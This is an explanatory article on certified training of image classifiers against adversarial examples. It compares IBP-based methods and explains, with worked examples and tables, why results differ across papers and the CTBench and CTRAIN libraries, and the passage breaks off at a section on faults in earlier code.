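# Why certified-training results differ between implementations of the same method, and how shared benchmark libraries control for it

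## Certified training and the two accuracies it reports

Certified training is a family of methods for training neural networks, mostly image classifiers, so that a program can later prove that small changes to an input will not alter the network's answer. The methods are a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered, sometimes too slightly for a person to see, so that a network misclassifies them. Many early defences looked effective until researchers devised stronger attacks. Certified training therefore aims for a guarantee that covers every change within a specified limit, including changes no one has thought of.

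Certified-training papers report two figures for each method. Natural accuracy measures how often the network is right on ordinary images, and certified accuracy measures how often a program can prove the network right on every slightly altered version of an image. When a second group trains the same method on the same data, either figure can differ from the published one by several percentage points, which makes it hard to tell a better method from a better-tuned one. Two shared libraries are meant to remove that doubt. CTBench, from ETH Zürich and the Sofia institute INSAIT, is a common codebase and benchmark that Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) presented in *CTBENCH*. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) used CTRAIN, from RWTH Aachen University, in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* to compare methods over the whole range of trade-offs between the two accuracies.

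### The perturbation box and the worst-case loss

A network receives an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel and colour, which researchers in this field scale from 0 to 1. The perturbation radius ε is the largest change allowed to any single number. At ε = 8/255, each colour value may independently rise or fall by up to eight of its 255 brightness steps. The permitted inputs form a box centred on the original image. In symbols, the condition is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where δ is the list of changes and ‖δ‖∞, its ℓ∞ norm, is the largest absolute value in that list.

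Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights θ to lower a loss L, which is large when the correct class y scores poorly against the others. Robust training lowers the largest loss found anywhere in the box, averaged (E) over the training images x:

min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

The inner maximum is the difficulty. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, as De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) note in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, so training methods approximate it from below or from above. The usual approximation from below is an attack called projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts at a random point in the box, moves every input value a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, clips the result back into the box, and repeats. The loss at the point it reaches cannot exceed the maximum. Training on such points goes by the name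 of adversarial training. For an approximation from above, one bounds the network's outputs over the whole box and derives from those bounds a figure that the loss cannot exceed, the verified loss. Hence

attack loss ≤ worst-case loss ≤ verified loss.

Natural accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share on which a given attack fails. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier, a program that searches for proofs, establishes the correct class throughout the box of allowed perturbations. Adversarial accuracy can't exceed natural accuracy, because the box includes the unmodified image, so an image that the network already gets wrong counts as a success for any attack. Certified accuracy can't exceed adversarial accuracy, because a certified image's box contains no misclassified point for an attack to find.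 The true share of robust images lies between the adversarial and certified figures.

A failed attack can make a network look more robust than it is. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a small network still classified a handwritten eight correctly under a PGD attack at ε = 0.1, with 200 steps and ten random restarts. An exhaustive search then found a point in the same box that the network classified as a two.

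Certified accuracy can underestimate a network's robustness by far more than adversarial accuracy overestimates it. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mao and colleagues trained a network with PGD at ε = 2/255 and measured 88.67% natural and 72.41% adversarial accuracy. Its certified accuracy was about zero, because their verifier could not prove or disprove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The network may well be robust on most of them, but nobody can prove it in reasonable time. A network they trained with MTL-IBP, a certified training method defined below, reached 78.82% natural, 67.69% adversarial and 64.41% certified accuracy.

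### Interval bound propagation by hand

The simplest way to bound a network's outputs is interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron through the network one layer at a time. Gowal and colleagues write each interval as a centre μ and a radius r. A linear layer with weights W and biases b produces a new centre Wμ + b and a new radius |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. A ReLU, the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0, is applied to each end of the interval. IBP takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

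Suppose a network has one input x in [−1, 1] and two neurons that each compute ReLU(x), and its output is the first neuron minus the second. The output is 0 for every x. IBP gives each neuron the interval [0, 1], with centre 0.5 and radius 0.5. The subtraction has weights 1 and −1, so the output's centre is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and its radius is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. IBP therefore returns [−1, 1]. An output of 1 would require the first neuron to output 1 while the second outputs 0. No x produces this, but the intervals do not record that the two neurons share an input.

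*Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) explains that interval arithmetic ignores dependencies between the inputs to a layer, which makes its bounds too wide, and that the excess grows as the bounds pass through further layers. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, give the example of a small network in which the correct class's score always exceeds another class's by at least 0.3. IBP's bound allows the other class to lead by up to 0.6, so IBP fails to certify a network that is robust. They also found that most linear and convolutional layers in trained networks widen the intervals by a factor of 10 to 100.

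To see how this affects training, suppose the toy network chooses between two classes, with a margin (the correct class's score minus the other's) of 0.5 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). The margin is always 0.5, so the answer is right throughout the box, but IBP can't prove it because it places the margin between −0.5 and 1.5. Under the usual two-class loss, ln(1 + e^(−margin)), the true worst case is 0.474 and the IBP figure is 0.974. Gradient descent on the IBP figure shrinks this gap. It can scale down the weights on the two neurons, or lower their biases until both output 0 across the box. Both changes suppress the subtraction, which was useless in the toy network. In a real network, though, the difference between two similar neurons may be what distinguishes a cat from a dog, and losing it lowers accuracy on unmodified images.

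In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) stated the restriction exactly for networks of two linear layers without ReLUs. The true output radius is |W₂W₁|ε, which takes absolute values after multiplying the weight matrices, so terms of opposite sign cancel. IBP computes |W₂||W₁|ε, which takes absolute values first. (For the toy network without its ReLUs, the radii are 0 and 2.) The two agree for every box only if, for each pair of an input and an output, all the paths between them through the hidden layer contribute with the same sign. When the weights involved are all nonzero, one can choose only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in a d × d product matrix, or 19 out of 100 when d is 10. In experiments on ReLU networks, Mao and colleagues found that IBP training makes the weights almost satisfy this condition.

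A second pressure towards simplicity comes from neurons that output 0 throughout the box, because they have the tightest intervals of all. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) observed in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* that IBP training drives neurons into this state, where they contribute nothing to classification. Interval-certified networks may still be expressive in principle. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) cites a proof that they can approximate functions universally, but also a later proof that interval certification has fundamental limits.

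Most papers use the same five combinations of dataset and radius: MNIST (handwritten digits) at 0.1 and 0.3, CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 8/255, and Tiny ImageNet (64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes) at 1/255. The figures below are percentages from CTBench, by Mao and colleagues.

| Setting | Natural accuracy, ordinary training | Natural accuracy, IBP | Certified accuracy, IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 99.50 | 98.87 | 98.26 |
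| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 99.50 | 98.54 | 93.80 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 91.27 | 67.49 | 55.99 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 91.27 | 48.51 | 35.28 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 | 47.96 | 26.77 | 19.82 |

Some of the loss in natural accuracy comes from robustness itself, whatever the training method. CTBench allows a rough separation on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where PGD training gave 78.71% natural accuracy and 35.93% adversarial accuracy. The IBP network had almost the same adversarial accuracy, 35.48%. About 13 of the 43 points of natural accuracy that IBP gave up were also lost under adversarial training, and the other 30 seem to come from making robustness provable with loose bounds.

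### The methods and their losses

Training on tighter bounds has mostly produced worse networks. Müller and colleagues, following earlier work by Jovanović and colleagues, attribute this to harder optimisation problems. IBP has stayed "at the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training methods", according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026). The later methods differ in how they soften it.

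The IBP loss itself is the ordinary cross-entropy loss with worst-case scores put in:

L_IBP = ln(1 + Σ_{i≠y} exp(u_i)),

where u_i is IBP's upper bound on the score of class i minus the score of the correct class y. Gowal and colleagues trained on the mixture κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · L_IBP. The IBP term is a true upper bound on the worst-case loss. The mixture need not be one when κ is above 0, since the loss on the unmodified image may be lower than the worst case. Since 2021 the name "IBP" has usually meant the version with the starting weights, extra penalty terms and batch normalisation (a rescaling step between layers) that Shi and colleagues introduced.

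*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced CROWN-IBP, which first runs IBP forward to get an interval for every hidden neuron. It then encloses each ReLU between two straight lines over that interval and works backwards from the output, tracking how the output depends on the input. In the toy network, ReLU(x) lies between x/2 and (x + 1)/2 on [−1, 1], so the difference of the two neurons is at least x/2 − (x + 1)/2 = −0.5, where IBP gave −1. The lower lines 0 and x are also valid, but using either one for both neurons gives a bound no better than IBP's. The training loss uses a weighted average of the two bounds on each margin, with weight β on the linear bound and 1 − β on IBP's, and β usually falls from 1 to 0 during training. Because both bounds are valid, their average is too, and the robust part of the loss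 remains a true upper bound.

The original CROWN-IBP computes a separate bound for every class, which takes too much computation for a dataset with 200 classes. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020), by Xu and colleagues, avoids this with loss fusion, which treats the loss as one more layer of the network and directly computes a bound that is still an upper bound. The name "CROWN-IBP" is used for both versions. CTBench uses it for the fused version, while Kaulen and colleagues switched fusion off on CIFAR-10 because results were generally better without it.

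SABR, from Müller and colleagues, applies IBP to a small box inside the full one. A PGD attack finds a point with high loss. SABR shifts this point inwards just far enough that a box of radius λε around it fits inside the full box, then computes the IBP loss on the small box alone. At λ = 1 this is IBP, and as λ approaches 0 it becomes adversarial training. Suppose λ is 0.2 in the toy network and the attack stops at x = 1. The centre moves to 0.8, the small box is [0.6, 1], and the difference of the neurons lies in [−0.4, 0.4] instead of [−1, 1]. The SABR loss is not an upper bound on the worst-case loss, because the worst point may lie outside the small box.

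TAPS divides the network instead of the input. In *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) run IBP through the earlier layers to get a box of possible values at the dividing point, then run PGD inside that box, with a separate attack for each wrong class. The differences the attacks find replace u_i in the formula above. IBP overestimates and PGD underestimates, so the errors partly cancel, but the result is not guaranteed to be a true upper bound. Training the two parts together also requires a rule for passing gradients from the attack back to the edges of the box, and this rule has its own constant to set. The final objective multiplies the TAPS loss by the IBP loss. STAPS starts the same procedure from SABR's small box.

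De Palma and colleagues proposed something much simpler, MTL-IBP:

L = (1 − α) · (attack loss) + α · L_IBP.

Whether this exceeds the worst-case loss depends on α and the image. Suppose an image has an attack loss of 0.5, a true worst-case loss of 0.7 and an IBP loss of 5. The formula gives 0.59 with α = 0.02, which is too low to be an upper bound, and 0.725 with α = 0.05, which is just high enough.

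For the toy network, whose true worst-case loss is 0.474, the definitions give the following values, with κ = 0 and without the extra IBP factor in TAPS and STAPS.

| Method | Loss on the toy network | Always an upper bound? |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.974 | Yes |
| CROWN-IBP, β = 1, lower line x/2 | 0.693 | Yes |
| SABR, λ = 0.2 | 0.644 | No |
| TAPS, divided after the ReLUs | 0.974 | No |
| STAPS, same division, λ = 0.2 | 0.644 | No |
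| MTL-IBP, α = 0.1 | 0.524 | No |

The margin is the same everywhere here, so no value falls below 0.474 and there is no lower value for an attack to miss. TAPS gains nothing over IBP here because the dependency is lost before the point where TAPS divides the network. TAPS has an advantage in deep networks, where IBP's errors compound from layer to layer.

Researchers call the losses in the lower four rows "unsound", but this doesn't make the certificates invalid. After training, the weights are fixed, and a verifier checks the network over the full box of radius ε. Its proof is valid however the weights were chosen, although a poor training loss can reduce how many images it can certify.

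The reason the unsound losses work better is less settled. In the TAPS paper, Mao and colleagues argue that the key is a precise loss, one close to the true worst case but still easy to optimise. De Palma and colleagues tested this by varying α and λ, and found that better approximations of the worst-case loss did not necessarily improve the accuracies. They attribute good results to having a single parameter that moves the loss between the attack loss and the IBP loss, and setting it well for each problem. If they are right, results should depend heavily on tuning.

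### One training run, stage by stage

Most comparisons use CNN7, a network of seven convolutional and fully connected layers with over ten million weights. The example here is the schedule that Mao and colleagues used for Tiny ImageNet in CTBench. Before the schedule starts, an implementer chooses how to normalise and crop the images, how many to process in each batch, and which ones to use when computing the batch normalisation statistics.

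The implementer also chooses the random seed and the distribution of the starting weights. Shi and colleagues calculated the factor by which the average interval widens per layer at the start of training. With Xavier initialisation, a common default, the factor is √n/4 for a layer with n inputs, or 45 when n is 32,768. Bounds that grow this fast are useless within a few layers. Their alternative, IBP initialisation, draws the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the factor exactly 1.

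The next stage is warm-up, which trains the network on the ordinary loss with ε at 0 for a few epochs (passes through the training images). CTBench uses one warm-up epoch for Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-10 and none for MNIST, while Kaulen and colleagues allow up to five in their search.

During ramp-up, ε grows from 0 to its full training value, because IBP training that starts at the full radius tends to diverge. Shi and colleagues count this stage as part of the "warmup", while CTBench uses that word for this stage alone. Ramp-up takes 80 epochs in the Tiny ImageNet example, but Shi and colleagues cite an earlier CIFAR-10 schedule in which it took 800, after 100 epochs of warm-up. The implementer chooses the length and shape of the ramp-up curve, whether κ and β change during it, and how strongly to weight two penalties from Shi and colleagues, one on widening intervals and one on an imbalance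 between active and inactive neurons. For every method that includes an attack, the implementer also chooses the number of PGD steps, their size and the number of restarts.

Training then continues at full radius. This radius need not equal the one used in testing. Gowal and colleagues found that training with a larger radius gave robust networks that generalise better, and CTBench trains at 0.2 for the MNIST test at 0.1. The method's own setting (λ, α or the place where TAPS divides the network) matters throughout, as does the strength of ℓ1 regularisation, which penalises the absolute size of the network's weights to limit overfitting.

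The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, falls towards the end of training. In the example, it starts at 0.0005, drops to a fifth of its value at epoch 120 and again at epoch 140, and training stops at epoch 160. Someone must choose those epochs, the factor, and which weights to keep. For methods such as MTL-IBP that give no good signal for picking the best point in training, CTBench averages the weights from several points instead of keeping the final ones.

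The remaining step is verification, which can be incomplete or complete. An incomplete verifier computes a lower bound on each margin. If every bound is positive, the image is certified; otherwise the result is inconclusive, as it was when IBP gave a lower bound of −0.5 on the toy margin. A complete verifier would decide every case given unlimited time. The usual technique is branch and bound, which splits the problem according to whether a given ReLU is active, bounds each part separately, and splits again where a bound is still too loose. The toy network needs only two cases. When x is negative, both neurons output 0, and when x is positive, both output x, so a verifier that tracks linear expressions computes x − x = 0. The margin is 0.5 in both cases, which completes the proof.

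A real network has thousands of ReLUs, and the number of cases can double with each split, so every complete verifier is given a time limit. Gowal and colleagues allowed their exact solver ten minutes per image before falling back on a method that needs less computation. CTBench allows 1,000 seconds, as do Kaulen and colleagues. An image that is still unresolved when the time runs out counts as uncertified, so the reported accuracy depends partly on the choice of verifier and time limit.

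## Published results: how far the reported numbers disagree

Two groups that train the same method rarely make all of these choices alike, and their results can differ widely. The table below compares three sources, with natural accuracy first and certified accuracy second, in percent. The "original" column holds the figures that Mao and colleagues copied from earlier papers into their CTBench results, and the next column holds their own. Kaulen and colleagues trained a range of networks for each method with CTRAIN, so they picked one that compared well with the original figure and another that compared well with CTBench's.

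| Setting | Method | Original | CTBench | CTRAIN, matched to original | CTRAIN, matched to CTBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 97.67 / 93.10 | 98.54 / 93.80 | 98.55 / 93.89 | 98.52 / 94.00 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 98.18 / 92.98 | 98.48 / 93.90 | 97.98 / 93.22 | 97.94 / 93.25 |
| | SABR | 98.75 / 93.40 | 98.66 / 93.68 | 98.77 / 93.43 | 98.75 / 93.55 |
| | MTL-IBP | 98.80 / 93.62 | 98.74 / 93.90 | 98.66 / 93.73 | 98.66 / 93.73 |
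| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 66.84 / 52.85 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 71.40 / 55.54 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 71.52 / 53.97 | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.78 / 59.86 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| | SABR | 79.24 / 62.84 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 81.96 / 64.11 | 80.15 / 64.44 |
| | MTL-IBP | 80.11 / 63.24 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.95 / 63.99 | 79.87 / 64.54 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.94 / 34.97 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 52.59 / 35.09 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
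| | CROWN-IBP | 46.29 / 33.38 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 55.11 / 33.77 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
| | SABR | 52.38 / 35.13 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 56.06 / 34.26 |
| | MTL-IBP | 53.35 / 35.44 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 55.29 / 34.49 | 54.18 / 35.27 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 25.92 / 17.87 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 34.24 / 20.79 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 25.62 / 17.93 | 28.44 / 22.14 | 32.38 / 20.71 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
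| | SABR | 28.85 / 20.46 | 30.58 / 20.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 | 42.10 / 27.42 |
| | MTL-IBP | 37.56 / 26.09 | 35.97 / 27.73 | 39.80 / 30.45 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

SABR on Tiny ImageNet has the widest gap. Its natural accuracy is 28.85% in the original paper and 42.10% for one of the CTRAIN networks, and its certified accuracy varies by 8 points. The 13-point difference in natural accuracy is larger than the 12-point gain from IBP to MTL-IBP reported in the original papers on this dataset. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP has the widest gap, with 9 points in natural accuracy and 7 in certified accuracy.

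A change in natural or certified accuracy alone may only reflect a different trade-off between the two. Mao and colleagues tuned for certified accuracy and treated any gain in natural accuracy as a bonus. At 2/255, their CROWN-IBP network has 3.1 points more certified accuracy than the original and 3.9 points less natural accuracy. Across all six methods and five settings in CTBench, certified accuracy rose in 26 of the 30 cases, but natural accuracy rose with it in only 14. A different trade-off can't fully explain those 14 cases, nor can it fully explain the differences between the original and the matched CTRAIN network in 11 of the 16 rows above. The matching was loose in places. At 8/255, the SABR network that Kaulen and colleagues matched to CTBench's has 3.4 points more natural accuracy and 1.1 points less certified accuracy.

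The reported results differ least on MNIST, where natural and certified accuracy each vary by less than one point for every method. Kaulen and colleagues suspect that training with IBP has reached a performance limit on MNIST, which would explain why different recipes give similar results. Certified accuracy also varies little on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where all 16 figures lie between 32.59% and 35.44%, although CROWN-IBP's natural accuracy varies by 9 points.

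Even when sources report similar numbers, those numbers may not settle which method is best, because the differences between methods are also small. On MNIST, IBP's certified accuracy is 0.5 points below MTL-IBP's in the original papers but 0.3 points above it in the last column. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CROWN-IBP's natural accuracy is 2.7 points below IBP's in the original papers, almost the same in CTBench, and 2.5 points above it in the first CTRAIN column. On Tiny ImageNet, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is higher than SABR's by 5.6 points in the original papers and 6.8 in CTBench, but by only 1.6 in the first CTRAIN column.

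Kaulen and colleagues did not train TAPS or STAPS. CTBench's results for these two methods are within 1.7 points of the published figures, except for STAPS on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where CTBench reports a natural accuracy of 77.05% and the published figure is 79.76%. Mao was first author of both the TAPS paper and CTBench, so shared habits may explain some of the agreement.

### The first attempts to reproduce IBP

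The disagreement goes back to the first large IBP networks. Papers of that period gave error rates, which are converted to accuracies here. Gowal and colleagues reported natural accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 70.16% at 2/255 and 49.49% at 8/255. IBP bounds certified 44.12% and 31.56% of the test images, respectively, and their exact solver raised these figures to 50.02% and 32.04%.

The following year Zhang and colleagues trained IBP again as a baseline for CROWN-IBP. They were unusually well placed to do so, because the team included Gowal and another original author and used the original codebase and the largest of the original networks. The table gives natural accuracy and the accuracy certified by IBP bounds. Gowal and colleagues had lowered κ, the weight on the ordinary loss, from 1 to 0.5 during training, and Zhang and colleagues also tried lowering it to 0.

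| Setting | Gowal's figures | Re-run, κ from 1 to 0.5 | Re-run, κ from 1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.94 / 97.08 | 98.92 / 97.25 | 98.86 / 97.19 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.34 / 91.79 | 97.88 / 91.53 | 97.26 / 91.27 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 70.16 / 44.12 | 66.23 / 41.52 | 60.78 / 44.81 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 49.49 / 31.56 | 50.99 / 27.32 | 41.57 / 29.19 |

On MNIST, the re-run kept the original training settings, including the κ schedule, and its results came within half a point of the published ones. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy was 2.6 points lower than published at 2/255 and 4.2 points lower at 8/255. Lowering κ to 0 recovered the certified accuracy at 2/255, but left natural accuracy 9 points below the original.

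Zhang and colleagues explain the gap at 8/255 in a footnote. They had learned from Gowal's group that the published network needed an extra PGD term in its loss, which made the training resemble MTL-IBP. The loss defined in the Gowal paper does not include this term. Certified accuracy without the term was 26.48% under IBP bounds and 27.09% with the solver. The re-run was 0.8 points above the original's 26.48%, which Zhang and colleagues credit to a revised schedule with a smaller batch and later cuts in the learning rate. The footnote covers only 8/255, so it is unclear whether the extra term also explains the shortfall at 2/255.

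Zhang and colleagues also say that the original CIFAR-10 networks were trained at 1.1 times the test radius, whereas the 2018 paper describes the two radii as equal. Anyone who worked from the paper alone would have used the wrong loss and the wrong radius.

Gowal and colleagues had found a much larger discrepancy when they retrained a competing method by Wong and colleagues, which uses linear relaxations instead of intervals. On MNIST at 0.3, their version reached 73.08% certified accuracy, compared with the 56.90% they quoted from the literature. They checked their own version with the exact solver, which may account for part of the 16-point difference. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, their version did worse than the published result, certifying 50.04% even with the solver, compared with 53.89%.

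### Why papers copy baseline numbers

Many papers avoid such surprises by not retraining competing methods. Mao and colleagues observe that papers often quote earlier results because of the computation required, even when the verifier and the time allowed for it differ. In their own experiments on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with the settings already chosen, training each of the six methods once took about three days in total on a single GPU, and certifying the six networks took another 13 days. Zhang and colleagues trained each of their CIFAR-10 networks for 3,200 epochs on 32 TPU cores.

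Quoting published baseline results can also be reasonable, because the inventors of a method have every reason to tune it well, and a rival who retrains it may not. Retraining baselines on one common schedule can also be unfair. Zhang and colleagues found a longer MNIST schedule that improved CROWN-IBP at the largest radius but made IBP one to two points worse. They kept IBP on its old schedule. Retraining both methods on the new one would have exaggerated CROWN-IBP's advantage.

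A result copied from another paper depends on the network, training schedule and verifier used there, but the new table rarely lists them. The table below shows how much the results reported for CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 vary. MN-BaB and αβ-CROWN are complete verifiers.

| | Original | CTBench | CTRAIN, matched to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural / certified accuracy | 71.52 / 53.97 | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.78 / 59.86 |
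| Network | Gowal's large network, without batch normalisation | CNN7 | CNN7 |
| Loss fusion | No | Yes | No |
| Training radius | 2.2/255 | 2/255 | Chosen by a search |
| Verifier | CROWN-IBP bounds | MN-BaB, up to 1,000 seconds per image | αβ-CROWN, up to 1,000 seconds per image |

The training schedules differed just as much. Zhang and colleagues trained for 3,200 epochs with batches of 1,024 images, while CTBench trained for 160 epochs with batches of 128. Mao and colleagues, who used one fixed random seed throughout, also report that the earlier papers gave the best of three runs.

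The same mixture affects comparisons between methods. In the "original" column of the first table, CROWN-IBP has 53.97% certified accuracy at 2/255 and SABR has 62.84%. The CROWN-IBP figure comes from an incomplete verifier and the SABR figure from a complete one, and the networks differ in more than the training loss. Some of SABR's 9-point lead must come from the method, since SABR still leads when both methods use the same network and verifier, by 6.5 points in CTBench and by 4.3 points between the CTRAIN networks matched to the original papers.

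Zhang and colleagues tried to compare IBP and CROWN-IBP fairly but only partly succeeded. They set aside the solver results for IBP and quoted the certified accuracies from IBP bounds instead. At radius 2/255, this gave 44.12% for IBP against 53.97% for CROWN-IBP, but at this radius they checked their own network with the tighter CROWN-IBP bounds. If the solver's 50.02% is used for IBP, CROWN-IBP's lead shrinks from about 10 points to about 4. That comparison is not fair either, because a solver might have certified more images for the CROWN-IBP network too.

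### Errors in the copies

Published numbers can also change when later papers copy them. For SABR on MNIST at 0.3, Mao and colleagues quote a certified accuracy of 93.40% from the original paper by Müller and colleagues, while Kaulen and colleagues quote 92.98% from the same paper. Both give the same natural accuracy, 98.75%. Kaulen and colleagues' table also lists 92.98% as the published figure for CROWN-IBP, so someone probably copied the wrong row. As a result, their own SABR network, at 93.43%, appears to beat the original by 0.45 points, when the gain is probably 0.03. The error doesn't affect their conclusions, because they count differences of up to half a point as similar performance.

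The two papers also disagree about who obtained the CROWN-IBP results. Mao and colleagues credit all five to the 2020 paper by Xu and colleagues that introduced loss fusion. Kaulen and colleagues credit the two CIFAR-10 results to Zhang and colleagues. For the MNIST and Tiny ImageNet results, they cite a 2021 paper by Xu and colleagues, but the paper listed under that citation is about a verifier.

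The results table in Zhang and colleagues' paper contains both MNIST results and the CIFAR-10 result at 2/255, given as error rates rather than accuracies. The paper can't be the source of the 33.38% at 8/255, because the best certified accuracy it reports at that radius is 33.06%. It also can't be the source of the Tiny ImageNet figure, because its experiments covered only MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each later paper therefore credits at least one result to the wrong source. This could mislead anyone who tries to reproduce the 2/255 result, because CTBench credits it to a paper about loss fusion, which Zhang and colleagues did not use.

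A smaller discrepancy concerns IBP on Tiny ImageNet. The abstract of the 2021 paper by Shi and colleagues gives a verified error of 82.36%, or a certified accuracy of 17.64%. CTBench quotes 17.87% from that paper, as do Kaulen and colleagues. The difference could reflect another network or another version of the paper, but neither later table has a note about it. A single paper can also give two figures for one baseline. Zhang and colleagues give the verified error of Gowal's IBP network on MNIST at ε = 0.3 as 8.55% in their introduction and 8.21% in their results table. The second figure matches the one Gowal and colleagues published for IBP bounds.

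These errors of 0.2 to 0.4 points are much smaller than the gaps on Tiny ImageNet, but they are as large as the advances that papers report on benchmarks where progress has slowed. In the original papers, MTL-IBP improves on SABR's certified accuracy by 0.22 points on MNIST at 0.3 and by 0.31 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

### Causes that published tables cannot separate

Correcting every copied number would still leave the larger gaps unexplained, because too many things change at once between sources. For CROWN-IBP at 2/255, the CTRAIN network certifies 5.9 points more than the original, but the network, schedule, training radius and verifier all differ, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed. Even matching numbers don't prove that two implementations behave alike, because a better-trained network checked with a weaker verifier may score the same as a worse network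 checked with a stronger one.

The 2018 IBP result at 8/255 is a rare case in which a gap between reported numbers can be traced to specific causes. The extra PGD term accounted for 5.1 points of certified accuracy, and the revised schedule recovered 0.8 of those points. Zhang and colleagues could identify these causes because they had the original code and could ask the people who had trained the network.

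## Code comparisons: the same method in different codebases

Zhang and colleagues needed the original code because a paper never describes everything its code does. Two groups can implement a loss from the same formulas and still train different networks. The best-documented examples in certified training involve batch normalisation, the rescaling step that Shi and colleagues placed after every layer of CNN7 except the last.

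### Batch normalisation and its three kinds of input

During training, batch normalisation takes the values that a neuron produces for the current batch of images and computes their mean m and standard deviation s. It then replaces each value h with

a · (h − m)/s + b,

where a and b are numbers that the network learns. Four images with the values 0, 0, 4 and 4 have m = 2 and s = 2, so with a = 1 and b = 0 they become −1, −1, 1 and 1. At test time, the output for one image should not depend on which other images happen to share its batch, so the network uses stored values of m and s. Most software obtains these by keeping a running average over the training batches. Programmers call the two behaviours training mode and evaluation mode.

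Leaving batch normalisation out of one layer can lower accuracy by more than most new methods raise it. Shi and colleagues trained plain IBP networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, averaging five runs for each design. Without batch normalisation, the networks reached 42.9% natural and 30.6% certified accuracy. Adding it after the convolutional layers changed each figure by about 0.2 points or less. Also adding it after the one hidden fully connected layer, where earlier networks had not used it, raised them to 46.2% and 33.0%. Batch normalisation helps partly because it centres the values around zero, which keeps more neurons active. With Shi and colleagues' full recipe, it raised the share of neurons that stay active throughout the box from 7% to 21%.

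Ordinary training sends only clean images through the network, but a single update in certified training may involve clean images, attacked images and interval bounds. The programmer has to decide which of them to use when computing the mean m and standard deviation s for batch normalisation. Once m and s are fixed, batch normalisation is a linear function and IBP can pass through it exactly, so an interval of radius r comes out with radius |a|r/s, where a is the layer's learned scale. The output radius therefore depends on which inputs were used to compute s.

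Suppose attacks move the four values above from 0, 0, 4, 4 to 1, 1, 3, 3. The mean is still 2, but s falls from 2 to 1. With a = 1, an interval of radius 1 shrinks to 0.5 under the clean statistics and stays at 1 under the attacked ones. With the same weights, a program that uses the attacked statistics therefore passes intervals twice as wide to the next layer. The table shows where each group takes m and s from. The row for Müller and colleagues is based on descriptions in later papers by De Palma and colleagues and Kaulen and colleagues.

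| Code | PGD attack in training | Losses and interval bounds in training | Test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | No attack | Clean images in the current batch | Clean images |
| Müller and colleagues | Stored averages | Clean images in the current batch | Clean images |
| De Palma and colleagues | Stored averages | Attacked images in the current batch | Clean and attacked images |
| CTBench | Clean images in the current batch | Clean images in the current batch | Clean images, over the whole training set |

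De Palma and colleagues departed from the earlier practice because the MTL-IBP loss, unlike those of IBP and SABR, includes an attack loss. They compute that loss and the IBP bounds with the same batch normalisation statistics. Kaulen and colleagues say it is unclear whether any of these choices makes a decisive difference. Their library, CTRAIN, follows Shi and colleagues for IBP and CROWN-IBP, and De Palma and colleagues for SABR and MTL-IBP. When they compare IBP with MTL-IBP, the two networks therefore differ in batch normalisation as well as in the loss.

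The choice of statistics at test time matters too, because changing a network's stored statistics changes the function it computes, even if its weights stay the same. In the example, pooling the clean and attacked values gives s ≈ 1.58, so the interval of radius 1 would have radius 0.63 at test time, compared with 1 in training. Running averages also lag behind a network that is still changing. If each new batch counts for a tenth of the average, a common default, and a neuron's mean jumps from 0 to 1, the stored value is only 0.41 after five batches and 0.65 after ten. In CTBench, Mao and colleagues avoid the lag by recomputing the statistics for testing, which takes little computation because it only requires passing clean images through the network.

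### Two faults in earlier code

Mao and colleagues report two faults in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, but they don't name the codebases. They say that the field has systematically ignored both faults and that only a careful reading of the code would reveal them.

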